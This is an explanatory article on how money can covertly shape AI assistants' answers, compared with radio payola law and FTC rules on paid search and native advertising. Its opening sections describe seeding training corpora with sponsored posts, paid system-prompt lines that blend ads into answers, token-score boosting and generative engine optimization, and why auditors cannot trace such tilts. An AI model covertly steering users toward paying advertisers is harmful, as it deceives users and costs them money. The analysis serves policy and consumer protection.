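# Paid influence over AI training data and answers, and the duty to disclose it

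## How money can reach what a model says

Paid influence over AI means giving money, or something else of value, so that the payer appears more favorably or more often in an AI model's answers. The models are large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The money can go to the developer, the company that builds the model, or to publishers, reviewers and people who post in forums, because developers build models from text that such people write and assistants look up more of it while answering. Radio stations and search engines sold favorable treatment long before AI assistants existed, and American law mostly responded by requiring somebody to tell the audience. How well disclosure works for AI depends largely on who receives the money.

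Jenkin's *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, written for the British consumer organisation Which?, cites a Lloyds Bank study that found 53% of UK adults turn to AI for help with their savings. The article discloses that Which? may earn a commission if a reader buys something. Around the start of December 2026, New York's Department of Financial Services asked firms for information about AI agents that deal with consumers. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) lists finding products and comparing prices among the uses the department had already identified. According to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026), the regulators want to know who pays when an assistant recommends a credit card or a bank account, though none of the four headings that Insurance Journal gives for the department's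 questions mentions payment.

Suppose a bank offers a decent savings account, though not the best on the market, and wants the model's answer to name it. The bank can pay to influence the answer in five ways.

### Before the model's release

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, and at the start of training it produces more or less random words. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, the training corpus, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the model better at predicting the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's guesses are random at first, but later it offers "right", "around" or "back". It keeps only the adjusted weights, not copies of the sentences. OpenAI's training text comes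 from public webpages, forums and blogs, from partners under agreements, and from users, human trainers and the company's own researchers.

The bank can therefore pay for text. It hires personal-finance bloggers and forum posters to praise the account, then waits for the developer's crawler, the program that collects webpages, to pick up the posts. The bank and the writers know about the payment, but the developer usually has no way to know. OpenAI filters out spam, but a competent sponsored article doesn't look like spam, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the size of its datasets in the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Any effect the posts have on the model's weights lasts as long as the model stays in service, and longer if the developer reuses the text to train the next one. Users see no sign of the payment, because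 the answer doesn't come from any particular document.

It is harder to say how much the bank would get for its money. Models recall brands roughly in proportion to how often those brands appear in pretraining text, according to the research that *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) reviews, and experimenters have changed the behavior of trained models by adding text to the corpus. But *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) tested 102 models on 42 categories of brand, and in 26 categories the brand that models named when asked for any example differed from the one they recommended. For running shoes, they named Nike and recommended Brooks. A bank that buys only mentions might therefore get models to name it without getting them to recommend it.

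Fine-tuning comes next. A freshly pretrained model continues text but answers questions badly, so the developer trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some examples show a question with a good reply. Others show two replies with the better one marked, and training on these is called preference optimization. Parikh traced brand recommendations through three openly published training pipelines and found that training on the sample replies mostly left them unchanged, while preference optimization moved them by 11 to 24 points, even though the preference data contained almost no brands. Parikh suspects that the shift comes from the AI judges that pick the better reply.

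A bank could pay the developer to add training examples in which the good reply to a savings question recommends the bank's account. The developer would then know what it had sold. If the bank instead bribed a contractor who writes the examples, the developer might not know. An advertising campaign has an end date, but this effect lasts until the developer retrains or retires that version of the model. To the user, the recommendation looks like any other.

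The same thing could happen by accident. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, point out that developers feed people's ratings of answers back into training. If some of those answers contained unmarked advertising, the model may keep favoring what was advertised after the sponsorship ends. But if developers remove the sponsored passages, the users' reactions will refer to things that are no longer there, and the model may learn to invent them.

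### While the model answers

Once the model is in service, its operator usually begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives and the user normally does not see. The operator may be the developer or another company, such as the maker of a budgeting app that runs on someone else's model. The bank can pay the operator to add a line to the system prompt. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) includes prompts like this, written for research on advertising auctions. They instruct the model to answer in exactly three sentences, mention the advertiser once, and join the answer and the advertisement "very naturally".

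Only the bank and the operator need to know about the line, though if the operator is a separate company, the developer could find it by checking the instructions. The effect stops when the operator deletes the line. A user might get the model to reveal its instructions, or someone might leak them, but users can't tell from the answer itself that the line is there.

An operator can get the same result without writing anything down, by raising the scores of chosen words. Before each word, a model gives every candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) writes the change as $z' = z + \lambda s$, where $z$ is the model's own score for a word, $s$ is a bonus and $\lambda$ sets the bonus's strength. If no other word gets a bonus, this multiplies the word's odds by $e^{\lambda s}$. For example, if the bank's name is a single word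 that the model would choose 10% of the time, setting $\lambda s = 1$ raises that to about 23%. Rival banks still come up, so no single answer looks wrong. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an advertising system built on this principle, as an alternative to prompts, rewriting and fine-tuning.

Retrieval is the fourth route. Many assistants turn the user's question into search queries, fetch documents, and use them to write the answer. This process is separate from training. OpenAI runs one crawler to gather training text and another for ChatGPT's search function, according to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024). Retrieval is also much quicker for the bank, because a page published this week can shape answers as soon as the search system finds it.

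Here too the money mostly goes to third parties. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes how this works in China, where a client pays a vendor whose network of accounts publishes articles on platforms that AI assistants search. The industry calls this generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that AI systems mention or cite a brand. Vendors advertise it openly, mostly for ordinary consumer brands but also for consumer-loan apps and stock-tipping services. A bank has a particular reason to pay others for praise instead of promoting itself on its own website, because AI search engines strongly favor third-party sources over pages that brands own, according to an audit cited in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026). *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) even suggests that niche providers invest in positive third-party reviews.

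The bank and the vendor know about the payment, and the publisher may too. The effect lasts as long as the page stays online and the assistant keeps fetching it. A user who follows a citation can read the page, which isn't possible with the corpus route, but the page may not mention the payment. The user may also see a different version of the page from the one the assistant read. Time magazine, for example, has sold advertisements that appear only in the version of a page it serves to AI crawlers and agents.

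The developer can also sell influence at this stage by letting a bid raise a document's rank in its own search. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, note that the resulting answer would still look unpaid, and that outside auditors rarely see the ranking scores that would reveal the payment.

The fifth route is an ad slot, a space beside or below the answer that the developer sells and labels, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. The payment is public, and the user sees the word "sponsored". The advertisement disappears when the campaign ends and, if the developer keeps its word, doesn't change the answer. Qiu and Mei found this arrangement, with variations, across the major assistants that carried paid advertising in May 2026, and they knew of no publicly documented system that auctioned places inside the generated text. The public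 record of what developers sell therefore covers mostly the mildest route, though it can't rule out private deals.

### Paying the developer and paying everyone else

The bank has to pay the developer for the ad slot and whoever operates the assistant for the system prompt. Fine-tuning normally means paying the developer too. The corpus and retrieval are open to anyone who can put text on the web, so a model can favor the bank even if its developer was never paid. The bank's money changes what people write, which then changes the model or the documents it retrieves. Anthropic, for instance, has promised that advertisers will not influence what its assistant Claude says, and it can keep that promise while Claude reads a web page that a bank paid for. Qiu and Mei make the general point that refusing advertising closes the channel the developer controls and leaves the others open.

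This is partly ordinary public relations, since banks have always paid for flattering articles and human financial advisers read them too. But a person who reads a sponsored article may see "paid post" at the top, and nothing ensures that an assistant will keep that label when it condenses five pages into a paragraph. The user also gets the summary from an assistant that appears to have no stake in the matter.

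An auditor can't tell the two kinds of payment apart from a model's answers alone, and Camargo gives a short proof. An operator could produce any pattern of answers an auditor might record by adding the right bonuses to the scores of an unbiased model, provided that model gives every answer in the pattern at least some chance. A developer could produce the same pattern by training it into a model's weights. So an auditor who finds a tilt toward the bank can't say, however many answers they collect, whether the developer sold it or the bank's bloggers caused it. The tilt doesn't show that anyone paid, either, since Parikh's models had firm favorites with no apparent sponsor. Inside access would help, and Camargo allows that timing measurements or the model's word probabilities might too.

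The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Qiu and Mei match disclosure to cases where someone pays the platform, and platform security to cases where outsiders steer what the model says. They also consider a platform that favors its own products, where no money changes hands, and assign that case to antitrust law.

### Four tiers of influence

The five routes describe where money enters, while Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence by what it changes, into four tiers, each harder to observe than the last.

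1. **Product mentions.** The answer names the bank's account.
2. **Framing of information.** The answer makes a whole category look better. If the bank is strong in fixed-term accounts, the answer dwells on their higher rates and passes lightly over the penalty for early withdrawal. It need not name the bank, so there is no phrase to label as sponsored.
3. **Redirection of behavior.** The assistant steers what the user does next, perhaps by suggesting a link or a follow-up question. The effect is strongest with agents, which act on the user's behalf. An agent that consults one comparison site and skips the rest has excluded every account the site leaves out, and the user never sees the choice.
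4. **Long-term shaping of preferences.** Over months of conversations the user comes to think of the bank as the safe, sensible one. An agent's stored memory can have a similar effect if it keeps a note favoring the bank.

Any route that reaches into the answer could produce most of these. For example, a paid article that the assistant retrieves might put the bank's name in the answer, or only the bank's view of savings. There is less evidence for the items lower on the list, and Qiu and Mei say direct evidence of commercial preference shaping in deployed systems is limited. They also concede that an agent's behind-the-scenes choice of tools doesn't fit neatly into any one tier.

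Their definition of influence is useful for all four. It is the probability that the model recommends the product with the intervention, minus the probability without it. For a system prompt, the operator can easily measure this by deleting the line and asking the question a few hundred more times. For retrieval, somebody with access can withhold the paid page. Influence through the corpus lasts longest and is among the hardest to check, because a clean comparison means training a second model without the paid text, and pretraining a leading model takes months, according to OpenAI.

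### Distortion and disclosure

Paid influence harms users when an assistant recommends a worse bank account over a better one because of the payment, or when users give the advice more weight than they would if they knew about the money. Payment alone doesn't show that an answer is distorted, because the paying bank's account might be the right one for the person asking. Qiu and Mei accept that users can gain when an assistant brings a relevant product to their attention.

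Disclosure can repair the harm only if somebody knows of the payment, there is a place to disclose it, and the user notices and adjusts for it. The ad slot meets at least the first two conditions. With the training corpus, the person who knows may be a blogger who took the bank's money two years before anyone asked the question and has no way to reach the person now reading the answer.

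## Radio payola and the duty to say who paid

In the 1950s, American disc jockeys were in much the same position as the bank's blogger. Record companies paid them to play songs, their stations often received nothing, and listeners didn't know about the payments. Congress responded in 1960 with a law that requires the people involved to tell the station about any such payment, and the station to announce it on air. Regulators still use that law, and in July 2026 they settled an inquiry into the country's largest owner of radio stations.

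### How payola reached Congress

Payola, or undisclosed payment for airtime, is older than radio. In the mid-1800s the London music publisher Novello had family members sing the songs whose sheet music it sold, according to Maloney's university lecture notes, *Payola*. American publishers later paid vaudeville performers to use their tunes. Some performers earned almost as much this way as from the theaters, according to Repyneck's *The Ghost of Alan Freed* (2006). The trade magazine Variety coined the word in 1938 by combining "pay" with the ending of either Victrola, a record player, or Pianola, a player piano, though Repyneck and Maloney disagree about which.

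Bandleaders took payola in the early years of radio, and by the 1940s disc jockeys were taking it too. The practice grew in the 1950s, when small record labels were competing with established ones for airtime. Some disc jockeys collected several thousand dollars a year, more than double their salaries. The older part of the industry complained loudly. ASCAP and BMI, two rival organizations that collect royalties for songwriters, were divided over the rise of rock and roll. By the mid-1950s, BMI's singles outnumbered ASCAP's by almost two to one, and ASCAP accused BMI of promoting payola, according to Performing Songwriter's *Alan Freed and the Radio Payola Scandal*.

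A House subcommittee was investigating rigged television quiz shows when it received a letter alleging that payola had a large influence on the choice of music. The subcommittee took up radio payola in November 1959, and 335 disc jockeys admitted taking payments. Few listeners had known about the practice, according to EBSCO's *Radio's Payola Scandal*. At the end of December, the attorney general sent the president the Department of Justice's *Deceptive Practices in Broadcasting Media* (1959), a report on the quiz shows and other corrupt practices in broadcasting.

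Dick Clark and Alan Freed, the committee's two famous witnesses, fared very differently. Clark, the host of American Bandstand, reportedly had ties to 19 music businesses, including seven small record companies and six small publishers, but only had to disclose them. Freed, who popularized the term "rock 'n' roll", eventually pleaded guilty to commercial bribery, which ended his career.

The Communications Act of 1934 already required stations to announce paid material. But this duty covered only payments to the station, and record companies were paying the disc jockeys. In September 1960 Congress added disclosure duties for everyone between the record company and the station.

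### What sections 317 and 507 require

Section 317 of the Act contains the station's duties, and section 507 contains everyone else's. (The United States Code prints section 507 as section 508, so both numbers turn up for the same provision.)

The announcement duty begins with a payment. Under section 317, as printed in *Title 47—Telecommunications*, this can be "any money, service or other valuable consideration", paid or promised, directly or indirectly. A free concert counts as a service. Things supplied free or at a nominal charge for use on a broadcast are exempt, so a label can send a station a record to play. The exemption does not apply if the supplier gets a plug in return. A hotel could lend a room for an interview, but if the host agreed to praise the breakfast in exchange, the station would have to announce the deal.

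The station has to announce who paid at the time of the broadcast, but it doesn't have to say how much. One announcement during the sponsored material is normally enough, and none is needed when the sponsor is obvious, according to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress. Listeners can tell who paid for a toothpaste commercial that names the toothpaste. They can't tell from hearing a song that someone paid the station to play it, so the exception doesn't cover paid airplay.

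Section 507 covers payments made to someone other than the station. If a label pays a disc jockey, both must tell the station before the broadcast. If the label pays the producer of a program instead, both must tell the producer's employer, the client who commissioned the program, or the station. Anyone who supplies a program to someone else must also pass on what they know about any payments for its contents. Suppose a label pays a producer $500 to put a song into a weekly show, and the producer's company sells the show to 40 stations. The producer tells the company, the company tells the stations, and each station announces the payment as though it had received the $500.

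This chain depends on people reporting against their own interest, so Congress also gave the station some responsibility for finding out about payments. Section 317(c) of *Title 47—Telecommunications* requires a station to use "reasonable diligence" to get the information from its employees and from the people it deals with directly on a program. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations and enforces these rules, expects more from stations where payola is a greater temptation. A music station whose playlist feeds the record charts has to do more than an all-news station, and having employees sign a promise not to take payola may not be enough. The FCC can waive the announcement where the public interest doesn't require one, which also removes the duty to report.

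Breaking the reporting rules is a crime under *Title 47—Telecommunications*, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, for each violation. The penalty applies to both the person who makes the payment and the person who accepts it. Stations face separate sanctions from the FCC, which also controls their licenses.

Paying for airplay is legal, and a label can buy as many plays as a station will sell, as long as the station announces that they were paid for.

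### Coase's defense of payola

The economist Ronald Coase thought the campaign against payola was mostly misguided. In *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting*, Coase (1979) treated payola as a price for scarce openings on a station's playlist. A Top 40 station might receive 50 or more singles in a week and have three or four openings, according to research that Repyneck cites. Playing a song helps to sell it, so record companies will compete for the openings. If they can't pay the station or its staff, they will spend the money on other kinds of promotion.

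Payment may even help the station choose records. A label that pays to promote a record nobody likes has wasted its money, so a high bid suggests that the label expects a hit. Thomas Hazlett, another economist, restated Coase's argument in the Financial Times in 2005. Bertram (2005), in *Department of You Couldn’t Make This Up*, ridiculed it as the claim that bribery is good because it helps the person taking the bribe learn what is best. That fairly describes what the argument implies but doesn't refute it. Maloney adds that disc jockeys have a reason to refuse bad records whatever the label pays, because labels won't pay a disc jockey who has lost their listeners.

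Coase also pointed out that music publishers had been trying to stop payola among themselves since the 1890s. They formed an association to do so in the 1910s and got a ban written into federal trade rules in 1933, but lost it when the courts struck down the law behind those rules. According to Washington City Paper, their private agreements usually collapsed within weeks because some members went back to paying in secret, or smaller firms outside the agreement kept paying and took the business. Josh Wright, a legal scholar quoted in *Payola Case*, finds the publishers' efforts unsurprising, since payola is a form of advertising and firms in any industry would gain by agreeing to advertise less.

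The sales figures fit Coase's argument, but they can't separate the effect of payola from a change in taste. Four big record companies had 78% of Billboard's top-ten hits from 1948 to 1955 but 34% by 1959. Rock and roll arrived in the same years, and the big companies were slow to record it. Maloney notes that much of the testimony against payola came from the recording side of the business, while station owners knew about the practice and don't seem to have minded.

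A statistical study by Rennhoff (2009), *The Competitive Effects of “Consideration Payments”*, found that the prohibition reduced musical variety and total record sales, as Coase's argument would suggest. But the prohibition may also have helped smaller labels get on the air, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it protected the big ones. Payola was expensive, and a small label may have a good record but not the cash to promote it.

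Coase's argument also applies more to a ban than to a duty to disclose. *Why Spitzer's Payola Attacks Will Harm Consumers*, a 2006 defense of payola, accepts that listeners might assume stations choose songs without being paid, but argues that this would justify stricter enforcement of disclosure, not a ban. On paper, federal law already requires disclosure instead of banning payola. In practice the difference may be small, because a label that wants a song to sound popular gets much less from a play announced as paid for. If no label will buy announced plays, a disclosure rule has the same effect as a ban, and Coase's objections apply to it too.

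### Selection as advice

Coase's opponents argue that when a disc jockey plays a new song, listeners take it partly as a recommendation from someone who has heard hundreds of records that week. Listeners who don't know the disc jockey was paid will give the choice too much weight. *Stealth Marketing and Editorial Integrity* (Goodman, 2006) made a broader case for disclosure across the media, including blogs. Goodman worried mainly that hidden sponsorship leaves people unable to trust any editorial judgment, including honest ones, and was less concerned that someone might buy a bad record.

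Paid influence matters more when people can't easily check the advice. Maloney compares disc jockeys with doctors who take money from drug companies. A listener can tell within a few plays whether a song is any good, but a patient who still feels ill can't tell whether a different drug would have worked better, and the doctor can always say that things would have been worse without treatment. So reputation keeps a disc jockey honest more reliably than it does a doctor.

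This seems right about the songs that listeners hear, but payola also keeps other songs off the air, and listeners can't tell that a record is missing if they have never heard it. Similarly, a customer with a savings account can see exactly how much interest they earned without knowing that another bank was paying more.

### When the worse product pays more

Suppose 1,000 people each ask an assistant where to put $10,000 for a year. Their current accounts pay 3%, or $300. Bank A offers 4%, or $400, and Bank B offers 4.5%, or $450. The accounts are otherwise identical. Half follow the assistant's recommendation, and the rest leave their money where it is. Bank A pays the assistant's operator $40 for each new customer, and Bank B pays $10.

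If the operator recommends B, 500 people each gain $150 over their old accounts. If it recommends A, they gain only $100 each, but the operator collects four times as much. If the operator has to announce that A paid for the recommendation, and 200 of the 500 people decide not to follow it, the result depends on what those 200 do next.

| What happens | Extra interest for users | Fees for the operator |
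|---|---|---|
| Operator recommends B | 500 × $150 = $75,000 | 500 × $10 = $5,000 |
| Operator recommends A and hides the fee | 500 × $100 = $50,000 | 500 × $40 = $20,000 |
| Operator recommends A and announces the fee; 200 people look around and find B | (300 × $100) + (200 × $150) = $60,000 | 300 × $40 = $12,000 |
| Operator recommends A and announces the fee; 200 people keep their old accounts | 300 × $100 = $30,000 | 300 × $40 = $12,000 |

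The hidden fee costs the users $25,000 and earns the operator $15,000. Everyone who followed the advice is $100 better off than before, so nobody is likely to complain, and a reputation for good advice could survive for years.

Disclosure makes the users better off as a group only if more than two-thirds of the 200, or about 133 people, find the better account. If fewer do, the announcement does more harm than good, because too many people have rejected a decent recommendation without replacing it. Goldman (2007) raised this kind of worry in *Stealth Risks of Regulating Stealth Marketing*, a reply to Goodman, by asking whether distrust of marketing leads people to misjudge what they read. A radio-style announcement wouldn't help users much here, since it would identify Bank A as the payer without mentioning that Bank B offers a higher rate.

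Disclosure could also work by changing what the operator recommends, but in this example it doesn't. Even after losing 200 customers, the operator makes $12,000 from A, and would make only $5,000 from B if all 500 people followed that recommendation. The operator therefore has a reason to switch only if fewer than 125 people follow the recommendation of A, which means more than three-quarters of the audience would have to ignore it. Whether people notice announcements at all is a question for experiments.

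The example also shows a limit of Coase's argument. Payment is a useful signal of quality when the seller profits by pleasing more people, but a bad one when the profit comes at the buyer's expense. Records sold for much the same price, so the record that more people would want was usually worth more to promote, and the highest bidder had some claim to be the best. With savings accounts, the highest bidder can be the bank with the worse offer. Suppose each bank earns 5%, or $500, by lending out the customer's $10,000. After paying interest, Bank A keeps $100 and Bank B keeps $50. Bank B can bid at most $50 for the recommendation, and Bank A can outbid it because it pays its customers less.

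### Enforcement since 2005

The 1960 law didn't end payola. In the 1980s, labels began to rely on independent promoters, middlemen who dealt with stations on their behalf. A 1996 telecommunications law let companies buy many more stations, so a label could then negotiate airplay across the country with a single owner. Repyneck concluded in 2006 that payola was still common and that the FCC had made it worse by creating exceptions, including one for friendship.

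Eliot Spitzer, then New York State's attorney general, brought the next big cases. He pursued the record companies, which hold no broadcast licenses and have little to fear from the FCC. Sony BMG settled for $10 million in 2005 and Warner Music for $5 million. Universal Music Group paid $12 million in 2006 over allegations that it had bribed radio programmers with baseball tickets, hotel rooms and laptops. In 2007 four large station owners, CBS Radio, Clear Channel, Citadel and Entercom, agreed to pay a total of $12.5 million to settle with the FCC. Macmillan's *Manipulating Playlists with Payola* gives these figures and also reports that prominent labels had at one time paid independent promoters up to $80 million a year. The three New York settlements total $27 million, or about four months of spending at that rate.

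Clear Channel, later renamed iHeartMedia, was the subject of the FCC's next major inquiry. In January 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to the agency that stations were offering artists more airtime for playing a free show and hinting that those who refused might get less. This reverses the usual arrangement, since the station makes the request and the artist performs in exchange. FCC (2026) calls it "showola". The agency warned broadcasters about it in February 2025 and then asked iHeart about the company's country music festival in Austin that May. An artist may legally play a station's event for free, but the payola rules apply if the station gives airplay in return without announcing the exchange.

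iHeart denied that any such exchange took place. Artists wanted the festival slots for the exposure, it told the FCC, and a short set worked like a movie trailer. The agency opened a formal inquiry in May 2025, sent more questions in February 2026, and ended the matter on July 9 with a consent decree, a settlement that has the force of an FCC order. iHeart paid no fine, as Music Business Worldwide's *iHeartMedia settles FCC ‘payola’ probe at its live music events* reports, and admitted no violation. The broadcast lawyer Oxenford (2026), in *FCC Consent Decree With iHeart Discusses how Exchanging Airplay for Discounts*, noticed that the FCC didn't identify any specific conduct that broke a rule, either.

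The settlement in the FCC's *In the Matter of iHeartMedia, Inc* (2026) included no fine, but it requires iHeart to tell every artist it invites that performing won't affect airplay, and to give performers an address for reporting suspected payola to the FCC. For its biggest events, and for all its concerts in ten cities, iHeart must publish the artists' names on a website, with a statement that their airplay may rise naturally around the time of the show. Its music stations must link to that page and mention it on air from time to time. If iHeart agrees to play someone more often in return for a performance, it must still make the ordinary announcement.

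iHeart must also send the FCC a list of the artists it invited to these events, whether they accepted, what it paid them, and how much airplay they received in the three months before and after the show. A comparison of this kind could expose a trade that no one reported. It won't settle much alone, since a festival gives stations an innocent reason to play the people performing at it, but a large rise for unpaid performers and none for paid ones would be hard to explain away.

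As of December 2026, the investigation is closed and the decree is in force. iHeart's first compliance report was due in early November, but the company doesn't have to include the airplay figures until its second report, in July 2027. The obligations expire in July 2029.

### Payola law and the training corpus

Suppose the bank paid its blogger $1,000, and the post ended up in a model's training corpus. Payola law doesn't apply, because no broadcaster is involved. But suppose Congress copied sections 317 and 507 into a law for AI developers, changing as few words as possible.

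The definition of a payment would not need to change, because the $1,000 is money and a free trip or a waived fee would be other valuable consideration. It also doesn't matter that the developer received nothing. This would have been a serious gap before 1960, but Congress dealt with it for disc jockeys by requiring the people who gave and received the money to report it.

The chain of reporting partly carries over to AI training data. If the blogger writes for a website that licenses its articles to the developer, the chain is much like the one for a syndicated radio show. The bank and the blogger tell the website, the website tells the developer when it delivers the articles, and a label could accompany the text. The developer could meet its duty of diligence by asking about sponsorship in its contracts with publishers, data vendors and the people who write its training examples. The duty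 in section 317(c) extends only to people a station deals with directly, and the developer deals directly with all of these.

Most pages on the open web reach the developer without any such deal. A crawler copies them, and the blogger may not know which developers took the post or when they will use it. Section 507 applies to people who prepare or supply material "intended for broadcasting", and a disc jockey could hardly deny knowing that a record would go on the radio. A blogger, however, could truthfully say that the post was for human readers. A rule limited to text intended for training would exempt that blogger and catch mainly the vendors who advertise that they can influence AI. A rule for all sponsored text would need a way to attach the disclosure to the page itself, in a form that crawlers can read and developers keep.

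Even if every payment were reported, the developer would have trouble knowing what to announce and when. A radio station can announce a payment when it plays the song. A model has no audience during training, and once people are using it, the developer usually can't tell whether the $1,000 changed a given answer. If the developer announced every payment that might have, and 300 financial companies had paid for posts in the training data, every answer about savings would need a list of 300 names. Few people would read the list, and it wouldn't help them tell good answers from bad ones.

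The iHeart decree suggests a partial substitute, since its website isn't tied to a particular song. A developer could likewise publish a list of the sponsored material it knows it trained on. Journalists and rival banks might read the list, but the person asking about savings probably wouldn't, and it wouldn't show whether the payments had changed the model's answers.

On radio, the exception for obvious sponsors is harmless because the audience that hears the material also hears the sponsor's name. The exception would do some damage if Congress copied it unchanged into a disclosure law for AI training data. A blog post with "paid for by the bank" at the top has an obvious sponsor, so nobody would need to report anything further, but the person who asks a model trained on the post never sees those words.

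Payola law fits much better when the bank pays the operator for a line in the system prompt. The operator takes the money, as a station would, and knows which conversations the line applies to, so it can put the announcement beside the answer. Congress would have to replace "broadcast" and decide who enforces the rule, but little else would need to change.

Enforcement is difficult in both cases. The FCC can pressure a station because the station needs its license, and every station has a known owner who is responsible for what it broadcasts. An AI developer has no comparable FCC license to lose. For text on the open web, the bank and the blogger are better targets because they know about the payment, and because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, can pursue sellers and the people they pay without having licensed either.

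## Federal rules on paid search results and sponsored content

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against hidden payments without a statute like section 317, because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Since the 1960s, the agency has applied that ban to newspaper columns, television infomercials, search engines and blogs. Payola law punishes a failure to report or announce a payment, whereas a hidden payment violates Section 5 only if it misleads the audience and knowing about it would probably have changed what people did.

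### The test for deception

The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016) restates the agency's 1983 test for deception. The test has three parts. A company must have said, done or left out something, this must be likely to mislead people who behave reasonably in that situation, and it must be material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide about a product.

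A comparison website can be deceptive even if every sentence on it is true. The FTC judges an advertisement by its "net impression", which includes the layout. If a site lists Bank A's savings account first because Bank A paid, but the page looks like an impartial review, it misleads readers about why the account came first.

A practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable people, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on what people have come to expect from the medium. In judging materiality, the FTC takes people's preferences as they are, whether or not they make sense. If readers would trust a recommendation less because they knew about a bid, the bid is material, even though Coase might tell them that a high bid is a good sign.

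A recommendation can also be deceptive without leaving anyone with a worse product. In the earlier example of the two banks, an operator who recommends Bank B's better account and hides the $10 fee may be deceiving users even though they lose nothing by it. An operator who recommends Bank A and says clearly that Bank A paid for the recommendation has probably met the test, although some users will still choose the worse account.

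A deceptive first contact is still deceptive even if the seller tells the truth later. In a 1976 case, the FTC found that an encyclopedia company's salespeople got into homes by posing as surveyors or as people delivering prizes. It ordered them to show a card stating the purpose of the visit before they went in.

### What the staff told search engines in 2002

In July 2001 Commercial Alert, a consumer advocacy group, complained to the FTC that seven search engine companies, including AltaVista, AOL Time Warner and Microsoft, were putting advertisements into their results without clear labels. FTC staff replied eleven months later in *Complaint Requesting Investigation of Various Internet Search Engine Companies* (2002). The staff declined to recommend a case against the seven companies, and instead wrote to search companies explaining what to disclose to avoid a future case.

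Search engines sold both paid placement and paid inclusion, and the staff treated them separately. In paid placement, a website pays for a higher position, so relevance alone doesn't decide its rank. In paid inclusion, a website pays to be in the index, the pool of pages from which the engine draws its results. The engine might otherwise have left the site out or added it later. Some companies also sold quicker review of a new site, more frequent visits from the crawler, or coverage of pages deeper inside the site.

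For paid placement, the staff wanted a label on the results themselves that made clear the listed site had paid for its position. Search engines had always ranked pages by relevance, so people would assume the first result was the most relevant. Eleven of the twelve search sites that the seven companies ran already separated paid results from the rest. Some used the label "Sponsored Links", which the staff thought was a step in the right direction. Others used "Spotlight" or "Featured Listings", or no label at all. A few had a second group of paid results under headings such as "Recommended Sites", which suggested endorsement rather than payment.

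For paid inclusion, the staff usually asked only for an easy-to-find explanation of how the program worked and how it affected results. The lighter duty makes sense if payment gets a page into the index and the engine then ranks it like any other page, because users lose nothing and have more pages to choose from. The staff even suggested that such a program might be a selling point.

The staff made two exceptions. If paid inclusion distorted the rankings, the company should disclose that prominently. And if every site in the index had paid to be there, the search engine was essentially an advertising medium and had to make that clear. The staff thought none of the seven companies adequately disclosed its use of paid inclusion.

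The staff admitted that they had little evidence about what users knew or wanted. They cited a Consumers Union survey in which 60% of American internet users had never heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. Once told, 80% said disclosure was important. But when asked how clear disclosure would affect their use of a search engine, 56% said it would make no difference, 30% said they would use it less and 10% said they would use it more. These answers are weaker support for materiality than the 80% figure suggests. However, the question was about choosing a search engine, and people might still skip a paid result on an engine they kept using.

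AltaVista, Terra Lycos and AOL responded that they already disclosed paid results adequately, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Trade Commission and Trademark Owners Call for Changes*.

### The 2013 letters

A journalist who had covered search engines since 1996 later complained in Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance* that the agency seemed to be failing to enforce its guidelines, and asked for a review of whether companies were following them. In June 2013, the FTC announced that paid results had become harder to tell from unpaid ones in recent years. Its staff updated the guidance and wrote to seven general search engines, including Google, Bing and Yahoo!, and to 17 of the busiest specialized ones for shopping, travel and local business.

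The staff asked for visual cues, labels or other techniques that people would notice and understand. In the covering letter to the specialized search engines, Engle (2013), the associate director for advertising practices, asked more broadly that companies either separate advertising from natural results or make clear if the results depend "at least in part" on payment by a third party. This applies to a comparison site whose results depend partly on such payment, even if it also considers interest rates.

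The staff also mentioned newer ways of searching, including social media, mobile apps and the voice assistants on phones, and advised that advertising should be clearly distinguishable whatever form search takes "now or in the future". Colored boxes and margins don't work in a spoken answer, so the disclosure has to be spoken too. In cases about audio advertisements, the FTC has required disclosures loud and slow enough for ordinary listeners to hear and understand. A written answer from an AI assistant presents some of the same difficulty, because it combines what used to be separate results into a paragraph, where one sentence may draw on both a paid page and an unpaid one.

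The 2013 wording seems broad enough to cover an assistant that sells places in its answers, though in 2026 the Commission made a proposal specifically about undisclosed steering by AI.

### Advertisements that look like something else

Commission staff wrote both search letters. The Commission itself endorsed the letters' conclusions in its December 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements. The statement was mainly about native advertising, which is made to look like the editorial content around it. Publishers had turned to native advertising partly because readers were skipping or blocking ordinary advertisements.

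The FTC had dealt with a print version of this problem in the 1960s, when a newspaper advertisement looked like an independent reviewer's column about local restaurants. The column gave details such as the chef's name, the cocktail service and whether there was dancing. It also listed prices, but the FTC didn't think these would show readers that it was an advertisement. The FTC suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" near the column in type large enough to notice, and warned that some advertisements might copy a news article so exactly that even this label would be useless.

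Later cases were more elaborate. In a 1989 case, an infomercial called "Consumer Challenge" promised to investigate whether a brand of sunglasses was an innovation or a rip-off. A bookseller mailed what looked like a review torn from a magazine, with a ripped edge and part of another article on the back. Each copy had a sticky note with the recipient's first name and the message "Try this. It works! J." More recently, sellers of weight-loss pills built fake news sites, some with the word "Advertorial" in small print at the top. The FTC alleged that the format was deceptive even with that label.

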